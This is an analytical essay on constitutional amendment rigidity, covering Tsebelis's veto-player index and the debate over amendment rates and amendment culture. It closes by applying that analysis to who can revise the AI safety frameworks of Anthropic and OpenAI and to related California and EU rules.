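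The published formulas are not entirely consistent, however. Belgium, which Lorenz ranked as the hardest to amend, scores only 0.707 because its formula omits the first parliament's vote to open articles for revision. The Netherlands also requires votes before and after an election, but its formula counts both, giving a score of 1.312. Counting Belgium's first vote as a simple majority in both chambers would raise its score to about 1.23.

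### What the index leaves out

In the example on the line, the assembly alone would score 0.667 on the index. Requiring the president's consent would raise the score to 1.167 whether the president stands at 50, where the veto does not change the core, or at 80, where it enlarges the core by 13 points. Tsebelis acknowledges this problem for referendums. If the voters' position lies between those of the two chambers, they are absorbed, meaning their veto does not enlarge the core, but the index still adds 0.5 for them.

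The theory establishes whether a provision can raise or lower rigidity, but not by how much. A referendum counts three times as much as raising the majority in one chamber from a half to two-thirds because the scores are calculated by adding up the thresholds. Lutz had to estimate his weights from the experience of the American states. Tsebelis's weights are at least simple, and he publishes the formulas, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the scores.

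The simplification distorts scores most when a constitution offers alternative amendment routes. Chile's constitution offered three, and Tsebelis found that their cores did not overlap. In theory, then, the required actors could always agree to replace an existing rule by at least one route. Yet Chile scores 1.19, well above the average of 0.89 for the book's countries, because the index scores the first route and deducts only a token amount for the others.

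Italy's score depends on the order in which its constitution lists the routes to an amendment. An amendment can pass with simple majorities in both chambers and a referendum, or with two-thirds majorities in both chambers and no referendum. The first route gives Italy its score of 1.095, while the second would give about 0.78. When Prime Minister Matteo Renzi tried to reduce the powers of the Senate, two-thirds of the senators would not have agreed, so he needed a referendum, which he lost.

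The index draws only on constitutional provisions, apart from the party make-up of the two chambers, which Tsebelis measured at the end of 2013. The distance between the chambers is based on seats rather than opinions, so two chambers run by different parties that agree on an amendment look further apart than they are.

Tsebelis calls the omission of preferences "significant and unfortunate" but saw no alternative, because preferences differ by subject and shift with coalitions and elections. The effects of an existing rule can also change, for example when a larger generation reaches retirement age under an old pension law. He knows of no measure of political polarization that covers enough countries, and a useful one would have to treat each issue separately.

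### From 94 democracies to 103

The index first appeared in Tsebelis's 2021 article and covered 94 democracies. He used the constitutions in force in 2013 in countries that scored at least 6 on the Polity index, which measures how democratic a country is. He also added Britain and Israel, which have no single written constitution. He left out other countries because governments there may ignore the constitution, in which case its amendment rule explains little.

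*Changing the Rules* lowers the cutoff to 5, which brings the number to 103. The formula is the same and the averages hardly change, with mean rigidity going from 0.88 to 0.89. The book gives the range of scores as 0.5 to 1.85, but the highest score in its appendix is Denmark's 1.51. The book also adds case studies of Italy, Chile and Mexico, which cover some of the politics that the index omits.

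### The prediction

A constitution is sure to have few and minor amendments only if its amendment rules are strict. Lax rules allow amendments but don't guarantee them. A country with an easy procedure may amend its constitution every year, or hardly ever if its politicians are content with the text or can't agree on a replacement.

As amendment rules become more rigid, both the average amendment rate and the spread of rates around it should fall, so researchers need to look at both. Suppose that politicians in half of all countries would like to amend every other year, and those in the other half almost never. Under lax rules, each group will amend about as often as it wants, so the rates will differ widely. Under strict rules, both groups will amend rarely, so the average will be lower and the rates will be closer together.

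Tsebelis has described the link between rigidity and low amendment rates inconsistently. His article concludes that rigidity is "sufficient but not necessary" for a low amendment rate. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* describes it as "necessary but not sufficient". Taken literally, the second version would mean that no country with an easy procedure could have few amendments, which contradicts the chapter's explanation that easy procedures only provide the opportunity to amend. The first version fits the theory better. Strict rules are necessary only to ensure that amendments will be few, since without them a low rate depends on what politicians want.

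Even the first version of the prediction is too strong when applied to the index rather than the core. Mexico scores 1.212, more than one standard deviation above the average, yet it amends its constitution very often. Tsebelis explains that its parties signed agreements and voted as one, which gave them more than enough votes to clear every hurdle. Mexico therefore had a small core, and the theory would expect frequent amendments, but nobody could have learned this from the amendment article. The index can only predict a tendency across many countries, and Tsebelis's regressions do find that both the average and the spread of amendment frequency fall as rigidity rises.

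## Amendment rates, amendment culture and whether the written rule matters

Mexico amends its constitution much more often than a score based on the written procedure would suggest. Some scholars would therefore measure rigidity by how often a country amends its constitution, whatever the amendment article requires.

### Reading rigidity from the record

The American amendment rate is about 0.11 a year. Germany has passed more than 60 laws amending its constitution, the Basic Law, since 1949. Its rate is therefore at least

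60 / 77 ≈ 0.78 amendments a year,

about seven times the American one. Tsebelis's index also makes the German procedure the easier of the two, so here both methods agree. They come apart over India and Spain. On that index both countries are among the most flexible fifth of democracies, with almost the same score. But India has amended its constitution more than a hundred times since 1950, and its rate is more than ten times Spain's.

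Marshfield (2018) and Versteeg and Zackin (2016), both of whom Tsebelis quotes, argue for using the observed amendment rate. Marshfield argues that the rate presumably reflects both the formal barriers and people's attitudes to amendment. Versteeg and Zackin leave the written rules out of their measure of entrenchment because they think political norms greatly alter the effect of those rules. The rate has some practical appeal because someone who wants to know whether a text will be the same in ten years cares about all the resistance to change, and using it avoids disputed weights for referendums and second chambers.

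But an amendment rate also depends on how often people try to amend. Suppose one country considers 20 serious proposals in a decade and passes two, while another considers two and passes both. Each has a rate of 0.2 amendments a year, although the first blocked 90 percent of its proposals and the second blocked none. Under Marshfield's measure, they would be equally flexible.

### What a count gets wrong

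Even counting the amendments involves choices. Ten of the 27 American amendments are the Bill of Rights, which the states ratified together in 1791, and the states also ratified two amendments in 1913 and two in 1933. If one counts years with at least one amendment, the total is only 16, and the rate falls to

16 / 237 ≈ 0.07,

or one every fifteen years instead of one every nine. Tsebelis counts years, because amendments from the same year have usually gone through the same procedure together. This prevents a package from counting ten times, but a country that rewrites a third of its constitution in one year gets the same credit as one that changes a single clause. The measure also cannot exceed 1, so it hides differences between the countries that amend most.

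Either way of counting gives trivial and major changes equal weight. The Twenty-seventh Amendment, which delays changes in congressional pay until after an election, counts as much as the Fourteenth, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the sale of alcohol and the Twenty-first repealed the ban, so the count records two changes although the law ended up roughly where it began. Contiades and Fotiadou add in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that one can judge an amendment's importance only in its political context. Reading the amendments' text would therefore not be enough to sort them by importance.

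Longer constitutions give people more to amend. Suppose every thousand words need correcting once a century. A 5,000-word text will then need five amendments and a 50,000-word text fifty, even if the two countries have the same procedure and attitudes. Tsebelis found in earlier work that longer constitutions change more often than one would expect from their procedures. Amendments also tend to add words, so frequent amendment may be part of the reason some constitutions are long.

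An amendment rate doesn't count the most drastic change, replacing the whole text. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be amended only if every state agreed, and Albert notes in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that it never was. Its rate of zero would make it look as rigid as a constitution can be, but the present Constitution replaced it after only eight years in force. Replacement is common elsewhere too. In The Sun's interview *made to be broken*, Albert puts the average life of a constitution at 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies.

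Some countries may replace their constitutions because they cannot amend them. John Burgess, an American political scientist, suggested in 1890 that a country's amending clause affects whether it develops peacefully or swings between stagnation and revolution. Of the nine constitutions in Tsebelis's data that are more than a hundred years old, six have rigidity scores below 0.9 and three have scores above 1.1, which fits Burgess's idea. But the data leave out constitutions that were no longer in force in 2013, so they cannot show whether flexible constitutions last longer.

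The amendment rate is also unreliable for a young text. The average democracy in Tsebelis's data amends its constitution in 28 percent of years. If every year carried that same probability, independent of the others, a constitution would have a 37 percent chance (0.72³) of going unamended for its first three years. A short record, such as that of a three-year-old safety framework, is therefore weak evidence of how rigid the text is.

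### When the measure is also the outcome

A study of whether hard procedures lead to fewer amendments can't use the amendment rate to measure how hard a procedure is, because the rate is also the outcome.

The 2009 index by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, which combines the amendment procedure with the amendment rate, has a milder form of the same problem. They regressed the amendment rate on features of the procedure and on other possible causes of political reform, such as economic development and ethnic divisions, and used the results to score each constitution's flexibility. Because they fitted the scores to the amendment rate, the scores will tend to follow it. The scores also provide rather little information about the written rules, and they correlate negatively with Lorenz's index of procedures. Ginsburg and Melton did not use the 2009 index in their later study.

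Using the amendment rate to explain something else, such as how long constitutions last, avoids the circularity. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions generally last longer if they are easier to amend, but that extremely flexible ones tend to end sooner. Tsebelis objects that their measure of flexibility comes from the amendments made, not from the rules, and that their curve turns in the middle of the range, not at the extreme. A political crisis could also cause both a burst of amendments and the new constitution that follows, so the data would show a high amendment rate before the replacement even if the amendments did not lead to it.

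### Ginsburg and Melton's study

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton wanted to measure attitudes separately from procedures. They define *amendment culture* as a population's shared attitudes about how desirable it is to amend the constitution, whatever the issue and however strong the pressure for change. They treat this as a baseline resistance, so amendments come more slowly where resistance is high than where it is low, even if the procedures are identical. People in some countries see the constitution as a sacred text to be changed only for major matters, while people in others give it little weight. Ginsburg and Melton cite India, Brazil and Mexico as examples of flexible cultures, and the United States and Japan as examples of rigid ones.

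Surveys asking people in each country how they feel about constitutional change would be the ideal data, but they do not exist for enough countries. Ginsburg and Melton instead use the amendment rate under the country's previous constitution. They reason that attitudes outlast a particular text, so a country that amended its old constitution often because its people saw nothing wrong with amendment should amend the new one often as well. A country still on its first constitution gets a zero.

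They applied this to as many as 790 past and present constitutions, from both dictatorships and democracies. According to *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* (Tsebelis, 2025), another chapter of *Changing the Rules*, they tried to predict the number of years in which a country amended its constitution. Their procedural variables were the required majority, the number of actors who can propose an amendment, the number who must approve it, and whether it must pass in more than one session. They also included judicial review, political constraints on the government, the previous amendment rate, and the constitution's length, scope and age.

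None of the procedural variables had a statistically significant effect. Requiring larger majorities or votes in several sessions was associated with more amendments, not fewer, as one would expect. Only the number of actors who must approve an amendment had the expected negative association. The previous amendment rate was a significant predictor, and Ginsburg and Melton concluded that amendment culture matters more than the choice of amendment rule.

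A statistically insignificant effect may still exist, since the data may be too noisy to detect it. Ginsburg and Melton allow for this, and consider it possible, and perhaps likely, that procedure and culture both affect flexibility. They found that once one knows how often a country amended its previous constitution, its present procedure adds little to the prediction.

### Whether the previous rate measures culture

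A country's culture score can rest on little evidence, as the American case shows. The United States scores zero because nobody amended the Articles of Confederation, and Albert remarks that on this measure its amendment culture is "fossilized". The score is consistent with the low amendment rate since 1789. But it is based on eight years in which any one state could block an amendment, after which Americans discarded the entire text, which hardly suggests that they thought constitutions untouchable. Countries without a previous constitution also score zero, even though they have no amendment record.

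Contiades and Fotiadou agree that culture matters but deny that a single number can measure it. They doubt that an amendment rate reflects the same attitudes in a dictatorship as in a democracy. They also argue that culture and amendment rates influence each other, because a country that amends often may come to regard amendment as normal.

Contiades and Fotiadou use the example of Greece, which requires a general election between two parliamentary votes on a constitutional revision. Ginsburg and Melton had suggested that such a delay gives public opinion time to change. Contiades and Fotiadou reply that Greeks choose a party for its general programme and hardly consider constitutional amendments when they vote. In their account, the main obstacle is distrust between the parties, which makes the large majority required hard to reach, and a compulsory five-year wait between revisions adds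 to the difficulty. The same election requirement could work quite differently in a country whose parties cooperate. Contiades and Fotiadou therefore prefer to sort countries into types, such as a "pragmatic" model and a "distrust" model, by looking at the procedure together with the party system, the courts and the legal culture. These types describe each country more fully but don't give researchers a variable to test.

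Tsebelis's main objection in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* is that countries often keep their amendment rule when they replace their constitution. He compared the rigidity scores of old and new constitutions for the countries in his sample that had both. The score was the same in the overwhelming majority of countries that were democratic before and after the change, and even in most of those that moved from dictatorship to democracy. A country with a lax rule under both constitutions would probably have a high amendment rate under both, and Ginsburg and Melton's method would attribute this to culture.

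This is a good reason to distrust the proxy, but it doesn't establish that the rule kept the amendment rate the same. If neither the rule nor attitudes changed, either could explain the stable rate. Ginsburg and Melton also included features of the present procedure in their regression. If those variables measured the rule perfectly, the regression would not attribute any of the rule's effect to the previous rate. But they are crude, and the poor agreement between rigidity indices shows how hard a procedure is to summarize. The previous rate may therefore be a second, indirect measure of the same procedure. We don't know how much of its predictive power comes from this, particularly since Tsebelis checked only countries that were democracies in 2013 and Ginsburg and Melton's sample is much wider.

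Tsebelis has a statistical objection as well. The political scientist Christopher Achen showed that adding the past value of an outcome to a regression can make the real effects of other variables disappear. Tsebelis illustrates the problem with invented data, in which he knows the true effects because he chose them. Each amendment rate y depends on three features of the procedure (A, B and C), something the researcher has failed to measure (O), the previous rate and random error:

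y(t) = 1 + 0.1A + 0.8B + 0.3C + 0.4O + 0.8y(t−1) + error.

He then estimates the effects without O, as a researcher who had not measured it would have to. With 100 observations, he gets these results.

| Variable | True effect | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 0.1 | −0.584 | 0.511 |
| Procedure B | 0.8 | 0.102 | 0.799 |
| Procedure C | 0.3 | −0.013 | 0.944 |
| Previous rate | 0.8 | 0.975 | 0.041 |

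The pattern resembles Ginsburg and Melton's results. The previous rate looks more important than it is, and the procedural features are insignificant, two of them with the wrong sign. But the standard errors for the procedural features are so large that a researcher would probably have missed effects of this size even with an unbiased method. All three estimates are within two standard errors of the true values. Tsebelis also gave the previous rate a large real effect, so the exercise shows how a regression can exaggerate an existing effect but not how it can produce one where none exists.

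He also objects on theoretical grounds that politicians deciding on an amendment today have no reason to care how often their predecessors amended a constitution no longer in force. This seems too hasty, because old habits could easily affect present decisions if voters punish politicians for tampering with the constitution, or if lawyers learn to try every alternative to amendment first.

### Culture as noise

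In his 2019 book *Constitutional Amendments*, Albert goes further than Ginsburg and Melton, concluding that attempts to measure amendment difficulty are bound to fail and may not be worth making. He argues that culture can speed up amendment, redirect it into other channels or disable it, and that politicians sometimes change the amendment rules without changing the text.

*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* answers that if culture makes amendment harder in some countries and easier in others, with no pattern, a comparison of many countries can treat it as random error. Tsebelis again uses a simulation, in which each imaginary country has a score for its written rules (average 5, standard deviation 2) and an unwritten component that varies much more (average 0, standard deviation 5). The true effect of written rigidity on amendments is −0.6. His estimate is −1.553 with ten countries,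 which is badly wrong, but −0.616 with 100.

The written rules explain less than 6 percent of the variation in amendments among those 100 countries. A researcher can estimate the average effect of the text almost exactly and still be unable to predict amendments in any one country. The average is enough to test a theory about constitutions in general, but it is little help to someone who depends on one particular constitution, and Albert's doubts are mostly about particular constitutions.

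The answer also requires the unwritten component to be unrelated to the written one. Otherwise the estimate of the rule's effect will be biased, however large the sample. If people who revere their constitution tend to give it a strict amendment rule, a regression will overstate the rule's effect by including some of the effect of their reverence. If strict rules lead politicians to develop ways around them, as Bryce suspected, the rule will look weaker than it would if everyone followed it.

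### Tsebelis's regressions

Tsebelis tested his index on 94 democracies, using Ginsburg and Melton's data on amendments. His outcome was the share of a country's democratic years in which it amended its constitution.

He found a standardized coefficient of −0.335, with a p-value of 0.0003. A country that scores one standard deviation higher on rigidity tends to have an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower, and chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a relationship. Because rigidity is the only explanatory variable, squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in amendment rates that it accounts for, which is only about 11 percent.

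The results in his book, which cover 103 democracies, are easier to translate into years. The fitted line there is

amendment rate = 0.506 − 0.284 × rigidity.

For the United States, with a rigidity score of 1.489, this predicts an amendment in one year out of twelve, compared with an actual figure of one in fifteen. For Mexico, with a score of 1.212, it predicts one year in six, but Mexico amends its constitution far more often than that.

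An ordinary regression assumes that countries are scattered equally widely around the line at every level of rigidity. Because Tsebelis expected more scatter among flexible constitutions, he used a heteroskedastic regression, which lets the spread change with rigidity, and checked whether this improved the fit.

He also expected the relationship to be clearer for important amendments, because politicians calculate more carefully when more is at stake. He therefore asked specialists on each country to sort its amendments into three classes. Fundamental amendments transformed at least one area of the constitution, for example by introducing an entirely new class of rights. Significant amendments altered an important feature without transforming it, and all others were classed as insignificant. Between one and six people rated each country for which he got answers, and he used the median rating.

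The table shows the book's results. The second column of figures applies the fitted line to a country of average rigidity that adds a referendum requirement, which raises its score by 0.5. The last two columns give the improvement in fit, first from letting the average rate depend on rigidity and then from letting the spread depend on it too. An improvement above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

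| Amendments counted | Average rate | Rate with an added referendum | Improvement from the average | Further improvement from the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.253 | 0.111 | 9.60 | 2.63 |
| Significant and fundamental | 0.117 | 0.043 | 7.02 | 12.09 |
| Fundamental only | 0.043 | 0.002 | 4.27 | 76.37 |

The model as a whole fits better for more important amendments, as Tsebelis predicted, but all of the improvement comes from the spread. The evidence that rigidity lowers the average weakens from row to row, from 9.60 to 4.27, though it remains significant. This may be only because fundamental amendments are rare, and rare events are harder to study. The estimated proportional effect is larger for more important amendments. An added referendum cuts the rate of all amendments by a little over half and the rate of fundamental ones by about 95 percent. The 95 percent figure shouldn't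 be taken literally, because it partly reflects the use of a straight line.

The narrower spread of amendment rates among rigid countries is weak evidence for Tsebelis's particular theory. An amendment rate cannot be negative, so if the average is close to zero, almost every country must be close to zero, and the spread will usually shrink as the average falls. Suppose that one group of countries amends at random in 20 percent of years and another in 2 percent. Over fifty years, the standard deviation of the observed rates will be about 0.06 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, even though politicians within each group are all equally keen on amendment. A narrower spread among rigid countries would therefore follow from any theory in which strict rules lower the average.

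Tsebelis repeated the tests with stricter definitions of democracy. For significant and fundamental amendments together, the full model outperforms one without rigidity at every cutoff, with p-values below 0.01. The results for all amendments are weaker. The p-value is 0.10 for the 72 countries that score at least 8 on the Polity index of democracy, and 0.06 for the 35 that score 10. Smaller samples could explain this, but the claim about all amendments depends partly on how strictly democracy is defined.

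These regressions compare countries that chose their own amendment rules. A country whose founders wanted a lasting text might adopt a strict procedure and also have citizens who dislike amendment. Tsebelis's main tests don't control for attitudes toward amendment or for the length of the constitution.

### Other ways to measure culture

Two studies measure culture directly instead of using the previous amendment rate. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2021) uses psychologist Geert Hofstede's national culture scores, which come from surveys of people's values. The study covers up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. Amendment rates were higher in cultures that were more individualistic and in those more comfortable with uncertainty.

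They suggest that individualists will support an amendment whenever it serves their own interests, and that people who dislike uncertainty prefer an entrenched constitution because it makes government predictable. The previous amendment rate was no longer significant once the regression included the Hofstede scores. The previous rate may have been a proxy for these broader attitudes, which would support Ginsburg and Melton's interpretation of it but make the proxy unnecessary.

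Tsebelis is not persuaded by the cultural explanation. In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, he argues that individualism should lower taxes before it affects constitutions, since individualists would not want to fund other people's benefits. Yet across 28 democracies, he finds that more individualistic countries collect more income tax. He also finds no detectable relationship between a country's dislike of uncertainty and how much its economy fluctuates. These checks are rather rough, since rich countries tend to be individualistic and to have high taxes, and he doesn't adjust for income. The quality of the culture scores is a better reason for caution. Hofstede's original surveys covered IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, and later researchers found that the answers to a 2013 version of the questionnaire were not very consistent with one another.

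The other study, by Blake and colleagues (2023) in the *American Political Science Review*, looks at social capital, meaning civic participation and trust. They argue that amending a constitution takes a lot of organizing and bargaining, and that both are easier where people trust one another and join in public life. They studied 57 democracies using Tsebelis's rigidity index and survey measures of political trust, group membership and civic activism (signing petitions, joining boycotts and protesting). Countries with stricter amendment rules had fewer amendments, while countries with more trust or activism had more. Group membership made no clear difference.

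Blake and colleagues followed 80 democracies over time, which controls for lasting differences between countries. In all but South Korea and Denmark, amendments became more likely when civil society was more active. In the 16 countries whose rigidity score varied, amendments became less likely as the score rose. Most of that variation came from elections that made the party makeup of the two chambers more or less alike, rather than from new amendment rules. This result therefore supports Tsebelis's theory of who can block a change more than judging rigidity by the amendment article alone.

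A study of 47 American states between 1987 and 2009 found that when social capital rose in a state, its legislature proposed more amendments. The size of the legislative majority a state required had no clear effect on the number of proposals, but its referendum rules affected how many amendments voters ratified.

Tsebelis welcomes the comparison over time but disputes the one between countries. He points out in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* that the effect of activism comes mainly from petition signing, and that Blake and colleagues never explain why signing petitions should lead to amendments. Measuring social capital by trade union activity or mass mobilization would have produced a negative relationship. With so many possible indicators, one will probably correlate with amendment by chance.

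In his reanalysis of the 57 countries, only civic activism remains significant alongside rigidity, and only when he counts all amendments. He describes rigidity as always significant, but in his book's tables its effect on all amendments just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when he tests it together with either political trust or group membership.

Party politics could also explain some of what these studies attribute to culture. Mussel's doctoral dissertation, *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, counts the parties whose votes an amendment needs, given the amendment rule and the distribution of seats. Across countries, legislatures with more of these veto players were less likely to pass an amendment during their term, even after controlling for the rule itself. In American states where an amendment needs support from both parties, amendments were more likely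 when the largest party had more seats. These results fit Tsebelis's explanation of Mexico's frequent amendments, which does not depend on Mexicans having an unusually relaxed view of their constitution.

### What would settle the dispute

Ginsburg and Melton disagree with Tsebelis less than the titles of their articles suggest. They accept that procedure probably has some effect, and Tsebelis accepts that where the procedure is easy, how often a country amends its constitution depends on politics. The two sides disagree about whether the written rule still helps to predict amendments once a country's past amendment rate is known, and about whether that past rate reflects attitudes or just an earlier version of the same rule.

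Their regressions estimate different things, so they don't contradict each other. Tsebelis compares democracies without controlling for the previous amendment rate, while Ginsburg and Melton control for it, as a proxy for amendment culture, in a sample that includes dictatorships. A useful first step would be to run Ginsburg and Melton's regression on democracies only, with Tsebelis's index in place of their separate procedural variables, and then run it again without the previous rate. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of countries, how much from the measure of rigidity and how much from the culture proxy.

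Countries that changed their amendment rule would provide better evidence. If the rule matters, a country should amend less often after making the procedure stricter, whereas if culture matters, the rate should stay about the same. Britain, Turkey and Taiwan changed their rules during the period Tsebelis studied, but he used only the years after the change so that each country would have a single score. The minority of countries that adopted a different rule along with a new constitution would add more cases. Even these comparisons need care, since politicians may relax a rule because they already plan to amend the constitution.

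Surveys could measure amendment culture directly by asking people whether they would object to changing the constitution, apart from any particular proposal. Researchers would have to ask before the amendments happened, or they could not tell whether attitudes had shaped the amendment record or the reverse.

Comparable records of failed proposals would also help. A low amendment rate with many failed proposals suggests that something is blocking change, and the stage at which they fail would show whether it was the legislature, the voters or the states. A low rate with few proposals is harder to interpret, because people may be content with the text or may have given up on changing it.

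## Who can rewrite a developer's safety framework

Safety frameworks have amendment rules too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* each have three sentences on how the company revises the document. A researcher can analyze these sentences like a constitution's amendment article by asking who proposes a change, who has to agree, and how much warning everyone else gets.

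### What the revision clauses require

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
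|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group, five named officers, or executive leadership |
| Who advises or reviews | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group, though leadership can decide without it | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland, for material updates |
| Who approves | Board | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | Not stated; the legal department oversees the process |
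| Notice | New text public by the day it takes effect, with a log of changes | Not stated | Changelog with reasons within 30 days after a material update |
| Can a change take effect at once? | Yes | Yes, no delay stated | Yes, no delay stated |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's safety leaders.

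If Anthropic's board decides by simple majority, the policy would score about 0.5 on Tsebelis's index, the same as New Zealand's constitution and at the bottom of his range. The Preparedness Framework can't be scored because one person can change it, and the index only covers rules that at least one assembly has to vote to change.

The board's approval covers only Anthropic's policy itself, and the company keeps many of its concrete plans elsewhere. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other protections. The policy names no approver for changes to the roadmap, and Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In April 2026, after achieving its goal of launching a set of research projects, Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for running them. The company's periodic Risk Reports describe the protections it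 has in place. It can depart from those descriptions if it reports any noteworthy departure, usually in the next report. Article V of the US Constitution also has different rules for different subjects, but it gives Senate seats the strongest protection, while the exceptions in Anthropic's policy make change easier.

The versions that Zhu collected from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI show how each company discloses changes to its framework, but not who approves them. DeepMind explained its changes from version 2.0 to 3.0 in prose and those from 3.0 to 3.1 in an itemised changelog. Meta itemised the changes in its version 2. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. Across all twelve developers with frameworks, Zhu also found nine files that a company had replaced with changed text without a new version label. Two of these replacements made a *material change*,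 which is one that alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

With no required delay, a company can revise a threshold while testing a model that might cross it. Greece guards against a similar problem by delaying electoral laws that pass narrowly. A developer could promise to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. Neither Anthropic's revision clause nor OpenAI's contains such a promise.

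In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite later than that, in August 2026, after its finding about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, the delay did not break a commitment.

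### Boards, trustees and absorption

By Tsebelis's definition, Anthropic's policy has at most three veto players: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board. The officer is an employee, and is probably a separate veto player only if the officer could refuse the chief executive without losing the job. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a veto player over amendments, because the board must consult it but can ignore its advice.

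As a hypothetical example, suppose views on how strict the policy should be run from 0 (no restraint) to 100. The chief executive is at 40, and five directors are at 35, 40, 45, 65 and 70. The existing policy is at 60, and the trustees, at 80, do not want it weakened. If the chief executive proposes 40, the three lowest directors prefer that to 60, so the amendment passes. The core, the set of policies that the required actors cannot agree to replace, runs only from 40 to 45, and consulting the trustees does not enlarge it.

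If the director in the middle were also at 40, the core would shrink to a single point. The board would then be absorbed, because it would never block anything the chief executive wanted.

Now suppose the trustees replace the director at 45 with one at 65. Only two directors will vote to loosen the policy, so it stays at 60, and the core runs from 40 to 65. The trustees have gained influence over the text by choosing who votes on it. In 2023, Anthropic said that the Trust's design insulated the trustees from any financial interest in the company and that they would elect a majority of the board within four years. If the trustees choose directors who share their views, the board will be much less likely to be absorbed. A director who hears mainly from management may still come to share its views after a few years.

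The new board in the example could block changes that loosen the policy but could not easily tighten it to 65, because only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board would have to persuade them or use its other powers, such as replacing the chief executive.

The Trust does have a veto in other matters. It has to approve the outside experts who review Risk Reports. If a major reason for Anthropic's decision to release a dangerous model is that competitors' models already pose much the same risk, both the board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report that makes this argument. Oddly, this means the company needs more consent on paper to rely on the argument once than to rewrite the policy that restricts its use.

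The chief executive, the officer and the board could therefore remove the Trust's vetoes by an ordinary amendment after consulting the Trust, which makes the vetoes only as secure as the rest of the policy. So far, changes to the policy have instead expanded the Trust's role. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust its power to approve reviewers, let it request an external review, and formalised regular briefings for the trustees.

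Anthropic's public record does not show whether its board is absorbed. The company issued eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period, so the procedure can be fast. But a board that examined each change and agreed with it would leave the same record as a board that never objects. A proposal that the directors rejected, or made management rewrite, would be better evidence, but neither Anthropic's revision clause nor OpenAI's requires the company to disclose such cases.

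At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals first, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and the members serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which does not have the power to "filibuster". The group therefore would not enlarge the core, even if its members disagreed strongly with the chief executive.

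OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The committee's views therefore matter mainly through its influence on the other directors. The board's power is weaker than a veto, because the directors have to find out about a change, agree among themselves, and overrule the chief executive after the decision. It would be as good as a veto if they always noticed and acted on changes they disliked, because the chief executive would then not propose changes that were sure to fail. Anthropic's board must approve a change before it takes effect, whereas a change at OpenAI stands until the board objects.

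Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents the committee with material updates "for oversight". This is weaker than asking for its consent, so the framework does not make the committee a veto player either.

Management can also reorganise the offices that are supposed to restrain it. The Head of Preparedness is one of the people who may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, an office inside the company is a weak veto player if the people it might oppose can abolish it.

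### The company binds itself

A safety framework differs from a constitution mainly in that the people it binds also amend it. The difference is partly one of degree, since constitutions also bind the legislators who help to amend them, but most constitutions give others a role too. The US Congress needs the states to ratify an amendment, the Danish parliament needs an election and then a referendum, and in many countries a court decides what the text means. At Anthropic, the officer who helps to propose amendments also approves model releases and rules on how to interpret the policy. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decisions on both the framework and releases, unless the board intervenes. The people whom the frameworks are meant to protect have no vote at either company.

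In veto player terms, this arrangement is vulnerable because everyone's position is likely to move at the same time. Suppose a competitor releases a powerful model, and the chief executive and all five directors in the earlier example come to want a policy 20 points weaker. After the Trust's appointment, the core ran from 40 to 65 and protected the policy at 60. It now runs from 20 to 45, so they can change the policy. Adding more directors who feel the same pressure would not have helped. The policy would have held if one actor whose consent was required had views that did not depend on the company's competitive position. This is the best argument for giving the Trust or an outside body a real veto.

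If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area without amending its framework. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI listed these sensible conditions when it announced the framework in 2025, but it also judges whether it has met them. Tsebelis's analysis of alternative routes applies here, since an extra route can never make change harder.

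### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they make a material modification, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues note that the Act allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

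In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must have a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria and assess it at least every twelve months. When they update the framework, they must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

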